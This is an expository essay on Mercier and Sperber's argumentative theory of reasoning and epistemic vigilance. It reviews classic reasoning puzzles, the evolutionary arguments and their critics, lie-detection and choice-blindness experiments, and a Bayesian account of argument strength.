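# The argumentative theory of reasoning and epistemic vigilance as grounds for a truth advantage

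## What do the argumentative theory of reasoning and epistemic vigilance claim?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber developed the argumentative theory of reasoning in cognitive science. They hold that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to exchange arguments, by finding reasons that persuade others and judging the reasons others offer. Epistemic vigilance, a companion idea, refers to the mental mechanisms people use to check what they are told, and who is telling them, to avoid being misinformed. Together, the two ideas bear on whether people who argue with one another end up closer to the truth.

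In a New Humanist interview, *Why do we use reason to reach nonsensical conclusions* (2017), Sperber recalls first proposing the theory as a "sketchy hypothesis", which Mercier developed and tested in his doctoral research. Mercier and Sperber made the full case in *Why do humans reason* (2011) and extended it in their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). By then they had added a second social use of reasons, justifying what one has said or done. In an encyclopedia entry, *Reasoning and Argumentation* (2025), Mercier calls this later version the "interactionist theory".

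### Three problems that people get wrong alone

A long philosophical tradition treats reasoning as a tool that improves the beliefs of the person who uses it. That view does not explain why only humans reason if reasoning is so useful, or why humans often reason badly. Mercier and Sperber (2019) call these two puzzles a double enigma in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*. Much of the evidence that humans reason badly comes from short problems that any adult who went to school knows enough to solve. Three of these problems recur in experiments on the argumentative theory.

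The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, uses four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant sees E, K, 4 and 7. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The tempting answer, E and 4, is wrong because nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, which allows consonants to have even numbers too. The K does not matter because the rule concerns only vowels. Elementary deduction is enough to solve the task, yet only about 10% of people solve it alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*.

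In the bat and ball problem, someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. The participant has to work out the price of the ball. Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or 5 cents.

In the marriage problem, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", and most people choose the last because they do not know whether Linda is married. In fact the answer is "yes" whether or not she is married. If she is, the married person is Linda, looking at Patrick. If she isn't, it is Paul, looking at Linda. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More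 Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), gave the problem to 215 people online. Only 19 answered "yes" and could give a correct reason; another nine answered "yes" for some other reason.

Psychologists call these problems intellective or demonstrable, meaning that one can show the right answer to be right from knowledge that everyone taking part already has. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, chose the bat and ball and the marriage problem for that reason, and because each has a wrong answer that feels right. Psychologists designed such problems to mislead, so a success rate of 10% is not an estimate of how often people go wrong in ordinary life. The narrower fact to explain is that most people don't correct their mistakes on these problems, even though a minute's reasoning could do it.

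### The dual-process explanation

The usual explanation comes from dual-process theories, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. They divide the mind into two systems. System 1 is fast, effortless and mostly reliable, but makes certain errors systematically. System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning, which is meant to catch those errors. On this account, "10 cents" comes from System 1, and people who give that answer have used System 2 too little or not at all.

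Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuition, but they doubt that this happens often enough to explain why humans have the ability to reason. People who reason about an intuitive answer mostly look for a justification of it, and reasoning can introduce mistakes of its own. These failures do not seem to come simply from a lack of effort, since paying participants, even substantial sums, generally does not improve their performance on reasoning tasks. In New Humanist, Mercier and Sperber also ask how one general-purpose device could be better informed than all the specialised intuitions it is supposed to repair.

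Mercier and Sperber argue that one-sidedness enters the Wason task when people look for reasons to back the cards they have already picked. Defenders of the standard view sometimes reply that the bias lies in the intuitions and that reasoning merely inherits it, but a variant of the task counts against this. Experimenters added a negation to the rule, so that a card with a vowel on one side must *not* have an even number on the other. Participants still chose E and 4, which is the correct, falsifying choice for this rule. The first, intuitive step picks out the cards that the rule names, which gives a wrong answer for the original rule and a right answer for the negated one, so it has no built-in preference for confirming things.

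Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning is itself a kind of intuition about reasons. Most thinking involves no reasons. A driver on the way to work, for example, does not justify each turn of the wheel. Reasoning starts when someone considers whether one statement supports another, and that judgment is ultimately intuitive too. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" strikes nearly everyone as a good argument, although philosophers still dispute why it is one. Mercier therefore describes reasoning as another System 1 mechanism. It is good at finding and evaluating reasons in exchanges with other people, and poor at other tasks.

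Both accounts predict low scores on the three problems, so those scores cannot show which account is right. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when the reasons come from someone else.

### Biased and lazy speakers, demanding listeners

*The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) states the predictions most clearly, using the example of a couple choosing a flat. Sarah wants the one in Soho, and Martin wants the one in Brooklyn.

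Martin argues for Brooklyn by pointing out that the rent is lower and that his commute would be shorter. He does not look for the merits of Soho, since these would not help him persuade Sarah. This is myside bias, the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes. Many psychologists call it confirmation bias, but Mercier and Sperber explain in New Humanist that they prefer "myside bias" because people do not tend to confirm ideas in general, only their own. When people are asked to deal with a claim they reject, they quickly find what is wrong with it.

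Martin will also be lazy. He has not considered that the move would lengthen Sarah's commute. When she says so, he can answer that she goes to work only twice a week and he goes every day. He could have prepared that answer in advance, but Sarah might equally have objected that her new route would run through unpleasant streets, or at rush hour, or that she has had the longer commute for years. It takes him less effort to offer a passable argument, see which objection she raises and answer that one. This works well enough in conversation, but very badly for a person solving the bat and ball problem alone, because nobody is there to object. One justification that Trouche and colleagues collected for the wrong answer was roughly that the bat costs a dollar and the total is $1.10, so the ball must cost 10 cents. A single subtraction would have revealed the mistake, because a dollar is only 90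 cents more than 10 cents, not a dollar more, as the problem requires.

As a listener, Sarah should behave differently. Mercier predicts that people are demanding and objective when they evaluate others' arguments, especially arguments against their own view. Poor arguments don't persuade them, but they recognise a strong argument even when it contradicts their beliefs or comes from someone they have no special reason to trust. This predicted difference between producing and evaluating arguments is the distinctive part of the theory. Many psychologists had already documented biased reasoning, but Mercier and Sperber added the claim that the bias is limited to producing arguments. In their 2011 article, they wrote without qualification that a genuine confirmation bias should occur only there. They were more cautious in a later interview with the literary scholar Brian Boyd, *Evolution and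 the Enigma of Reason* (Boyd, 2018), where they said that people evaluate objectively "not always but often enough".

"Objective" here describes how a listener grades an argument, and a listener can grade an argument fairly without changing their mind. Sarah may grant that Martin's shorter commute counts in favour of Brooklyn and still want Soho, because her other reasons outweigh it. Mercier is right to insist on this, but it makes the claim harder to test, since a defender can say that almost any stubborn listener weighed the argument fairly and found it insufficient. A useful experiment has to compare arguments of different quality and count how many people each one persuades.

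The theory also implies that people should reason best when they spend most of their effort evaluating others' arguments, which requires both dialogue and disagreement. Mercier adds a third condition, that the members of a group want the same outcome, such as a correct answer. People mostly produce arguments, rather than evaluate them, when they reason alone from a firm opinion or in a group that already agrees.

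### Epistemic vigilance

Mercier and Sperber explain why anyone would listen to a biased and lazy arguer by drawing on an earlier account of how people deal with the risks of communication. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from the fact that humans depend heavily on what others tell them. But the interests of speaker and listener rarely coincide exactly, so a speaker may gain by misleading. People would be harmed if they believed everything and would lose most of what they know if they believed nothing, so they need some way of adjusting their trust. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trusting people. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street, where pedestrians move easily among strangers because everyone watches everyone else a little.

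People direct this vigilance at both the source and the content of a claim. They consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and notice whether the claim fits with what they already believe, or at least with the few beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it. When the claim conflicts with an existing belief, the listener has to reject the claim or revise the belief. A listener will dismiss a drunk's report of a white elephant around the corner, but someone who guesses that a man is 22 will correct the guess when he says he is 29. The choice is harder when the listener is fairly confident in both the speaker and the old belief.

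A speaker whose word alone is not enough can get past this check by offering an argument. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy remarks to Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does. If she simply said so, Andy would probably disagree, so she says instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if not, he will probably believe her about something so easy to observe. A girlfriend in New York then looks like a good explanation for the visits. Andy doesn't have to trust Barbara's judgment about Steve's love life, because he accepts her premise and can judge for himself whether it counts against his conclusion.

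This does not remove the need for trust. Andy may still depend on Barbara for the fact about New York, and an argument built on false premises can be perfectly coherent. The bat and ball problem requires no such trust, since the listener can check every step without relying on the speaker. Sperber and colleagues describe several of their assumptions as rather speculative, but whether people have these mechanisms is a separate question from why they would have evolved.

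### From good judges to a truth advantage

If listeners can tell good arguments from bad, then arguments for true conclusions may change more minds than arguments for false ones, other things equal. This tendency is the truth advantage. In an example from Mercier, Sarah is about to take subway line A. Martin tells her to take line B, and she ignores him. He then says that line A wasn't working this morning, and she changes her plan. Now suppose line A is running normally and Martin is wrong that line B is better. Unless he lies or has misread a notice, he can offer only a weaker reason, such as that line B is usually less crowded. If Sarah responds to the quality of his reasons, he will change her mind more often when he is right than when he is wrong.

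Suppose further that somebody asks Sarah which line is better, lets her hear Martin out, asks her again and relies on her second answer. This is an example of a reflection procedure, which has people reconsider a judgment, alone or with arguments from others, and treats the later judgment as the better one. If Mercier and Sperber are right, whether the later judgment should be treated as better depends on how people reconsider. If Sarah thinks it over alone, she will mostly find more reasons for taking line A, and her second answer will be her first one held with more confidence. She will use her skill at judging other people's arguments only when she hears Martin's reasons.

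Mercier concludes that "argumentation allows good ideas and sound beliefs to spread." For this to follow from people being good judges of arguments, the truth must have the better arguments, and listeners must be able to follow them. Someone present must also have found such an argument and be willing to state it, and it must be strong enough to outweigh what the listener believed before. The bat and ball problem easily meets these conditions once one person has done the sum. For Soho against Brooklyn, it is not even clear what the true answer would be. Where the conditions do hold, the inference is simple enough to test. If people judge arguments well, good arguments should win more converts than bad ones, and people's judgments should be truer, on average, after they hear the arguments than before.

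## Why would evolution make people good judges of arguments?

The prediction that listeners judge arguments well comes from a theory about why communication survives. Sperber (2001) developed this theory in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, ten years before he and Mercier published their case for the argumentative theory of reasoning. He was responding to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who had written at length about how people gain knowledge from one another but, Sperber thought, too little about how they mislead one another.

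### What speakers and listeners gain

Communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average. If only speakers gained, natural selection would favour people who ignored what others said, and speakers would then gain nothing by speaking. If only listeners gained, selection would favour people who kept quiet.

A listener benefits from information that is true and relevant, while a speaker benefits when the listener believes something and therefore acts as the speaker would like. For the speaker's purposes, a false belief can be as effective as a true one. Sperber contrasts this with the dance of the bees, in which a worker that has found food shows the others its direction and distance. This leaves them about as well informed as if they had found the food themselves. Human speakers can invent, distort and omit information, and they often benefit from doing so.

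Sperber sets out the possible results of a single exchange as follows.

| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is truthful** | Both gain | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| **Speaker is untruthful** | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

A speaker gains if the listener trusts what they say, whether or not it is true, and otherwise wastes the effort of speaking. A listener who trusts the speaker gains only if the speaker is truthful.

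Neither complete trust nor complete distrust suits the listener, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a share *p* of messages are true, that believing a true one benefits the listener by *g*, and that believing a false one does harm *h*. Believing everything then yields an average of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h* per message. Believing nothing yields zero, so believing everything is better only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*). If a false message does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, more than 90% of messages must be true. A listener can do better than either by believing selectively, but only if the harm avoided outweighs the benefit lost by rejecting true messages.

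Sperber thinks repeated dealings do less to keep speakers honest than one might expect, even though people can refuse to believe anyone who has lied to them. A lie on one occasion is poor evidence about the next, when the speaker may have every reason to tell the truth. People also can't shop around for information as they do for goods, because everyone knows things that nobody else knows, if only about themselves. Permanently ignoring a friend or colleague would often harm the listener more than the occasional lie. Powerful people want loyalty as well as accuracy, so flattering them can benefit the speaker even in the long run. Listeners therefore do best to adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation.

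### An arms race over reasons

Even a listener who does this well will reject many true messages for lack of grounds to trust the speaker. The listener then misses the information, and the speaker fails to influence them. In Sperber's account, speakers can get some of these messages accepted by giving arguments for them.

Sperber supposes that listeners first evolved the habit of checking whether a message was consistent with itself and with what they already believed. The check catches some liars, because they find it hard to keep a story consistent for long. It also takes a lot of mental effort, and Sperber doubts that anyone would need it for their own perceptions and inferences, which are reliable enough without it. He concludes that it arose as a defence against other people. Speakers then began to display this consistency, using words such as "if", "therefore" and "but" to show how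 a claim followed from things the listener already accepted. This gave an advantage to listeners who could examine such displays closely, and then to speakers who could construct better ones. Since everyone both speaks and listens, everyone would end up with both skills.

People who can judge arguments can learn even from someone they distrust. A notorious liar, for example, can still convince them of a mathematical truth by giving them a clear proof.

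The same account allows for bad arguments. Listeners have to follow arguments at the speed of speech and cannot examine every one thoroughly, and everyday arguments usually leave out some steps. A speaker therefore needs an argument only good enough to pass the check this particular audience is likely to make. Sperber accepts that sophistry, the deceptive use of argument, is therefore part of what made arguing worthwhile for speakers.

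Mercier and Sperber concede that such a history can look like a "just so story", and that archaeology can hardly confirm it, so they look for signs of design in how people reason now. Human feet can be used for running, but their shape suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. If people reason best when they exchange arguments, that would be similar evidence that exchanging arguments is the main function of reasoning. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect people to judge arguments well, but only experiments can show that they do.

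### Checking the speaker and checking the message

A speaker's competence and honesty both vary with the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Assessing both for every speaker and every claim would take too much effort, so people also rely on general impressions. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy they looked. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. For attractiveness, which is a property of the face itself, the correlation was 0.69. The results show that the impressions are fast and stable, but not that they are accurate.

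Checking the content of a remark takes little extra effort, because it uses beliefs that the listener already has to bring to mind to understand the remark. Suppose Andy believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. The two claims conflict only because Andy also knows that medical training takes many years. He must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, and he will tend to make whichever change disturbs his other beliefs less.

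This check compares a message with the listener's beliefs, not directly with the world. If those beliefs are mostly true, the check will stop more falsehoods than truths. Where they are wrong, the listener will tend to reject truths that contradict them and accept falsehoods that fit them. For example, someone convinced that the ball costs 10 cents will tend to think the correct answer, 5 cents, is a mistake.

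A speaker can get round this with an argument that starts from beliefs the listener holds but has not connected with the question, as Barbara did when she mentioned Steve's visits to New York. Someone who says "10 cents" already knows how to add 10 cents and $1.10. But the listener still judges by coherence with existing beliefs. If the listener lacks the relevant facts or has them wrong, a sound argument may fail and an unsound one may succeed. So any truth advantage depends on what listeners already believe as well as on how well they judge.

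### How well do people filter what they hear?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people believe first and check later. They told participants they would be learning Hopi words, and showed them statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. The experimenters distracted participants during some of those signals, and participants later tended to remember the false statements from these trials as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically accept a statement as they take it in, and need further effort to reject it.

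Sperber and colleagues object that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to put effort into the question. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, by contrast, suggests a good deal about Patrick. When Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements that could be informative if false, they did not find automatic acceptance. So people do not believe everything they understand, although this result does not show that they reject the right things.

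Young children are also less credulous than people tend to think. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by the age of two they often contradict statements they think are false. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children between three and five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred a kind puppet's testimony to a mean one's. In the second, the experimenters told the children that a puppet always lied. The three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over understood that what it said was false. In the third, a mean puppet did not want the children to find a sweet. At around four, children began to see that it would lie about the hiding place, and they got better at this over the next two years. Mascaro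 and Sperber infer that preferring kind informants, understanding that a lie is false and understanding an intention to deceive are separate abilities.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian points out in *The evolution of testimony* (2013) that the experimenters in these studies told the children beforehand which puppet was mean or dishonest. The children could use this information, but the studies do not show that they could have found it out for themselves, as listeners usually have to.

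Adults are poor at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether the speaker is lying. In a typical experiment, people watch recorded statements by strangers and say which are lies. A review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, on which Michaelian relies, puts average accuracy at about 54%, when guessing would give 50%. People look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Vrij reviewed 46 studies of this sign. Five found that liars looked away more, six found that truth-tellers did, and 35 found no relationship.

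Such weak judgment makes a very bad filter. Suppose a listener is right 54% of the time about both truths and lies, and disbelieves whatever seems to be a lie. Out of 1,000 messages, 900 of them true, this listener would reject 414 true messages and 54 false ones. Filtering this way would be better than believing everything only if a false message did nearly eight times as much harm as a true one did good.

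In research on advice, people trust others too little rather than too much. Participants who have made an estimate and then see someone else's typically move at most about a third of the way towards it. If the two people are equally competent, moving halfway would usually bring them closer to the right answer. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues more generally that people are not gullible. In his view, they are more prone to reject true messages than to accept false ones, propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and false rumours do best when they suit what people already think and believing them has few consequences. This fits the content check well, but it gives less reason to expect people to reach the truth, because stubborn listeners avoid being misled partly by not learning much.

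Vigilance also seems to work worse on claims that spread through a whole population. People may notice in conversation that two witnesses are repeating each other, but Sperber and colleagues think they often miss this when thousands of people repeat a rumour or praise a guru. Each new believer then looks like further evidence, although nobody has checked the original source. Errors accumulate as a claim passes from person to person. If each of ten people passes it on correctly 95% of the time, it arrives intact only about 60% of the time. Institutions such as cross-examination and peer review partly make up for these weaknesses.

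### Honest speakers or vigilant listeners?

Michaelian agrees that communication must be reliable on the whole, or it would have collapsed, but he denies that listeners make it reliable. If listeners can barely tell lies from truths and communication still survives, most speakers must be honest. The few surveys of everyday lying support his view, since they find that most people lie rarely and a small number lie a great deal. He admits that this evidence is too limited to settle the matter.

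He explains this honesty by the drawbacks of lying. A liar has to invent something coherent, hold back the truth, and watch both their own behaviour and the listener's reaction. Most people also feel bad about lying. Listeners seldom spot a lie as they hear it, but they often learn of it later from physical evidence or other people, and the liar's reputation suffers.

On this view, listeners trust by default and become watchful only when something seems odd. Michaelian borrows an explanation of the 54% figure from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who compares lie detection to an exam. If everybody scores about 55 on a test of 100 true-or-false questions, it may be because ten questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and everyone guesses the other 90 and gets half of them right. Similarly, a few liars may be obvious to almost everybody, while people can only guess about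 the rest. This would explain why training and police experience hardly improve people's scores, and why scores differ so little between people.

In his reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), Sperber accepts that speakers are largely honest and attributes much of this honesty to the vigilance of listeners. Part of the dispute is over what counts as vigilance. Michaelian counts only the detection of lies as they are told. But a liar's reputation suffers only if listeners remember the lie and trust the liar less afterwards, which Sperber and colleagues would call vigilance towards the source. The mental effort of lying, by contrast, would discourage lies even if nobody was on guard, and Michaelian gives it more weight than reputation. Neither side has measured how much honesty each factor produces.

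More important for the truth advantage, the 54% figure comes from experiments in which listeners had only a stranger's statement and manner to go by. Those experiments did not test whether people can follow an argument from premises they accept. Michaelian allows that deliberate checking of this kind may be highly reliable, but he thinks it takes too much effort for people to do it often. If he is right, people may be good at judging arguments but seldom do it, and a procedure that got them to examine an argument could improve their beliefs even though casual listening does not.

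### Does a biased arguer gain anything?

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) points out that it is not obvious how speakers benefit from myside bias, which supplies reasons for what they already believe. Speakers clearly gain by convincing others of whatever is useful for them to have others believe, but that may not be what the speakers themselves believe. For example, someone who convinces the neighbours about where to find food may end up with less of it.

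Dogramaci divides disagreements by who has the better evidence. When two people disagree on the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misjudged it, so winning brings no general benefit. A speaker who knows they have better evidence can share it without being biased. A speaker who does not know whose evidence is better will push the worse view as often as the better one. Mercier, who read a draft, suggested that it is most efficient for each side to assume it is right and let the listeners work out the truth. Dogramaci answers that people who gave way more readily might reach the truth just as quickly, and that nobody has shown otherwise.

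Mercier and Sperber explain myside bias more fully as a division of labour. In their example, two engineers must choose a design for a bridge. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick prefers a cantilever. If each looks only for the merits of their own design and the faults of the other, each has to find half as many arguments, and together they still find them all. Dogramaci grants that this may work for bridges, but he doubts that it explains a bias in all human reasoning, because the reasons that bear on everyday choices are mostly easy to find, and when people miss them, myside bias itself is usually the cause.

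In a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article, the psychologist Christopher Wolfe describes an experiment in which he and a colleague told people which side of a question to defend in an essay. The writers were just as one-sided when they disagreed with the position as when they agreed with it. This suggests that the bias in arguing favours the case a person is trying to make, whether or not they believe it. Mercier and Sperber likewise write that speakers argue for whatever it benefits them to have others believe. This answers part of Dogramaci's question, but it does not explain why people who reason alone favour their own opinions. Wolfe also found that essays persuaded readers more when they stated and rebutted the other side, so the bias can make an argument less persuasive. This disadvantage is probably smaller in conversation, where a speaker can wait for an objection before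 answering it.

Dogramaci objects to the theory's account of how people produce arguments. He accepts that listeners must evaluate arguments accurately to benefit from communication, so the theory's account of evaluation could be right even if Mercier and Sperber are wrong about why people have myside bias.

### Other origins for reasoning

Some critics accept that reasoning began with argument but deny that argument is still its main function. The psychologist Jonathan Evans argues in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011) that the ability became "exapted", meaning that it took on a new use, for reflective thinking and for decisions that depend on imagining their consequences. He points out that politicians since 1945 have refrained from using their most powerful weapons, presumably because they could foresee the catastrophe. He also notes that success on unfamiliar problems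 is correlated with general intelligence and working memory capacity. Mercier and Sperber do not rule out this further function, but they suspect that imagination does more than reasoning to anticipate the future. They also argue that the well-known failures of solitary reasoning make more sense if its main function is social. If Evans is right, we should expect some people to improve their judgments by thinking them over alone.

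The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran follow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky in describing reasoning as a conversation that people have learned to hold with themselves, mainly to think. They find it odd that a tool for persuasion should lead people in groups to change their minds rather than defend their positions more skillfully. Mercier and Sperber reply that this overlooks the listener, since it would make no evolutionary sense to argue with people who could not evaluate arguments. They also ask why an ability for private thought should take the form of a dialogue, since computer programs designed to reason typically work without one.

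The cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles proposes instead that people argue to show off. On his account, those who expose a lie or an inconsistency in public gain status, and better knowledge is a side effect. Mercier and Sperber answer that people who wanted to impress would look for the best argument they could find, whereas most use the first passable one. They compare reasoning to a crow's tail, which is drab but does its job, rather than a peacock's. In a reply to critics, Mercier and Sperber (2019) also accept that signalling loyalty to a group may sometimes be a person's main goal in giving reasons, but deny that this goal must have shaped how the ability evolved.

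A more distant alternative is that people learn to argue the way they learn to read. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that many distinctively human ways of thinking evolved culturally rather than genetically, and the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes traces deductive reasoning to cultural practices of debate. Keith Frankish, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Mercier and Sperber, thinks people inherit some mechanism for handling arguments but learn most of its rules by arguing with others. This would explain why people's reasoning strategies differ so much and why instruction can change them.

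Evidence about untrained people gives the learning view some support. Wolfe cites experiments in which only about 35% of college students could identify the main claims and reasons in written arguments, and 37% failed to reject arguments that had no support. Mercier and Sperber reply that most tests of this kind measure knowledge *about* arguments. A capable arguer may be unable to label a premise, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to say what a verb is. The analogy works for labelling, but less well for the students who accepted unsupported arguments, because the theory expects listeners to reject such arguments.

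### Benefit to the listener and truth

If the evolutionary argument is right, it shows that selection favoured listeners who did better overall in ancestral conditions, which is a looser standard than believing what is true. When a false message does much more harm than a true one does good, the best filter will reject many true messages. When belonging to a group matters more than being right, people may benefit from going along with its doctrines, especially ones too obscure to test. And because checking arguments takes effort, listeners can benefit from letting some bad ones through.

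Conditions have also changed. Michaelian suggests that a strong readiness to believe may have suited people in small groups, where lies tended to come out later, but may suit them less well now that they deal with many strangers only once. People also argue about a wider range of subjects. According to Mercier and Sperber, most arguments are about very local concerns, such as who forgot to close the door or whether to walk or take the bus. The listener can often check the premises of such an argument and will soon discover any mistake. Listeners usually can't do either with an argument about monetary policy or the safety of a medicine. Skill at judging local arguments might carry over to these subjects, since people can recognise that one statement supports another whatever the statements are about, but the evolutionary argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

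## Do people judge other people's arguments better than their own?

It is hard to compare how people judge their own arguments and other people's, because the arguments differ. If listeners reject an argument that satisfied the person who made it, they may be stricter judges, or they may just have heard a worse argument than they would have made. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people judge one of their own arguments while believing that a stranger had written it.

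### Swapping the author

The researchers adapted a method called choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly alter the record of a person's choice and see whether the person notices. In an earlier study of moral opinions, many participants missed the change and then defended the opposite of the view they had stated.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online each solved five syllogisms, short deductive problems, with one premise left unstated. In a problem of this form, a participant might read that a shop sells apples and that none of them are organic, then have to decide what follows about the shop's fruit. The unstated premise is that apples are fruit. The valid answer is that some of the fruit is not organic, and a tempting wrong answer is that none of it is. Participants chose from five answers and explained their choice.

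Participants then saw the same problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and a different answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer. On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the experimenters had written the other explanation. On the remaining problem, the reminder was false. The experimenters told people who had answered wrongly that they had chosen the valid answer, and people who had answered correctly that they had chosen the most common wrong one. The "other participant's" answer and explanation were really their own. Someone who had argued that none of the fruit was organic would now read that argument as a stranger's, next to a note saying they had answered "some of the fruit is not organic".

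Afterwards the experimenters described the trick and asked who had noticed it. The main analysis covers the 108 people who had not. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer falsely presented as theirs. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers (42 of 64) and 41% of the arguments for the right answer (18 of 44). As a result, the number with the right answer rose from 44 to 68.

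The second experiment, with 174 new participants, added an earlier stage to test how critical people are of their arguments while writing them. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification, and could change their answer as they wrote. The swap came afterward. Justifying an answer did not improve it. Among the 86 people who later missed the swap, the percentages in the paper imply that about 11 of the 46 who started with the right answer abandoned it, and only about two of the other 40 switched to it. When these 86 people read their own arguments believing they were a stranger's, the number with the right answer rose from 37 to 55. They rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers (34 of 49) and 43% of those for the right one (16 of 37).

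### How good were these judges?

People were more discerning as readers than as writers, as Mercier and Sperber predicted, but they were not very good judges. Across the two experiments, they accepted a third of the arguments for wrong answers and rejected two-fifths of the arguments for the right one. Arguments for the right answer were about 1.8 times as likely to persuade them. Some of those arguments may have deserved rejection, since the researchers sorted arguments by the answer they supported, and people can choose the right answer for a bad reason.

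The overall rejection rates of 56% and 58% probably exaggerate how critical people were. To reject the argument, a participant only had to keep the answer on the screen, so someone who skimmed the page and moved on would also have counted as rejecting it. People can also come to hold a view that an experimenter has falsely attributed to them. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions. Participants corrected only half of the reversals, and the false answers led to lasting changes in their attitudes.

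Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests a sceptical reading, that the people who missed the swap were not paying much attention. Inattention could explain a high rate of rejection, but not the gap of about 25 percentage points between arguments for wrong and right answers. The gap is therefore better evidence for the theory than the high rejection rate.

This result has another possible explanation, though. People who had answered wrongly now saw the valid answer labelled as their own, and some may have recognised that it was right without finding any fault in the argument against it. In the second experiment, merely seeing the problem again did not help, but the researchers did not test whether seeing the valid answer without an argument would have helped just as much.

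The analysis also excluded participants who said they had noticed the swap, 53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second. They tended to be the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of participants who had answered correctly said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. If the people surest of the right answer were the most likely to notice, excluding them made participants look worse at recognising good arguments than they were. Many who said they had noticed may not have, since only 32% of them in the first experiment could identify the altered problem, and a random guess among the five would be right 20% of the time. The researchers excluded them all to be sure that everyone left had believed the argument was a stranger's.

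No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments. Both used American online workers. The swap used only two different syllogisms, so the size of the effect on other problems is unknown.

The swap made participants believe both that a stranger had written the argument and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues emphasize the disagreement. They think people judge any argument lazily if they accept its conclusion, whoever made it, and that people always accept the conclusions of their own arguments. No participant in these experiments read their own argument as a stranger's while still agreeing with its conclusion. If Trouche and colleagues are right, such participants would have accepted most of their own bad arguments.

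How much people trust the source of an argument may matter less. Mercier and Sperber report an experiment in which participants read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to influence how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made that effort.

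### What makes an argument strong?

Researchers can mark people's judgments of a syllogism right or wrong because a syllogism is either valid or invalid. Most everyday arguments instead make their conclusions more or less probable. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) proposed measuring the strength of such arguments with Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief in light of evidence.

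The key quantity is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the listener's prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after hearing the argument:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that a drug is safe, or odds of 2 to 3. Someone then argues that it is safe because a trial found no side effects. If the listener thinks that 90% of safe drugs and 30% of unsafe ones would show no side effects in such a trial, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. A second, independent trial with the same result would raise the probability to 86%.

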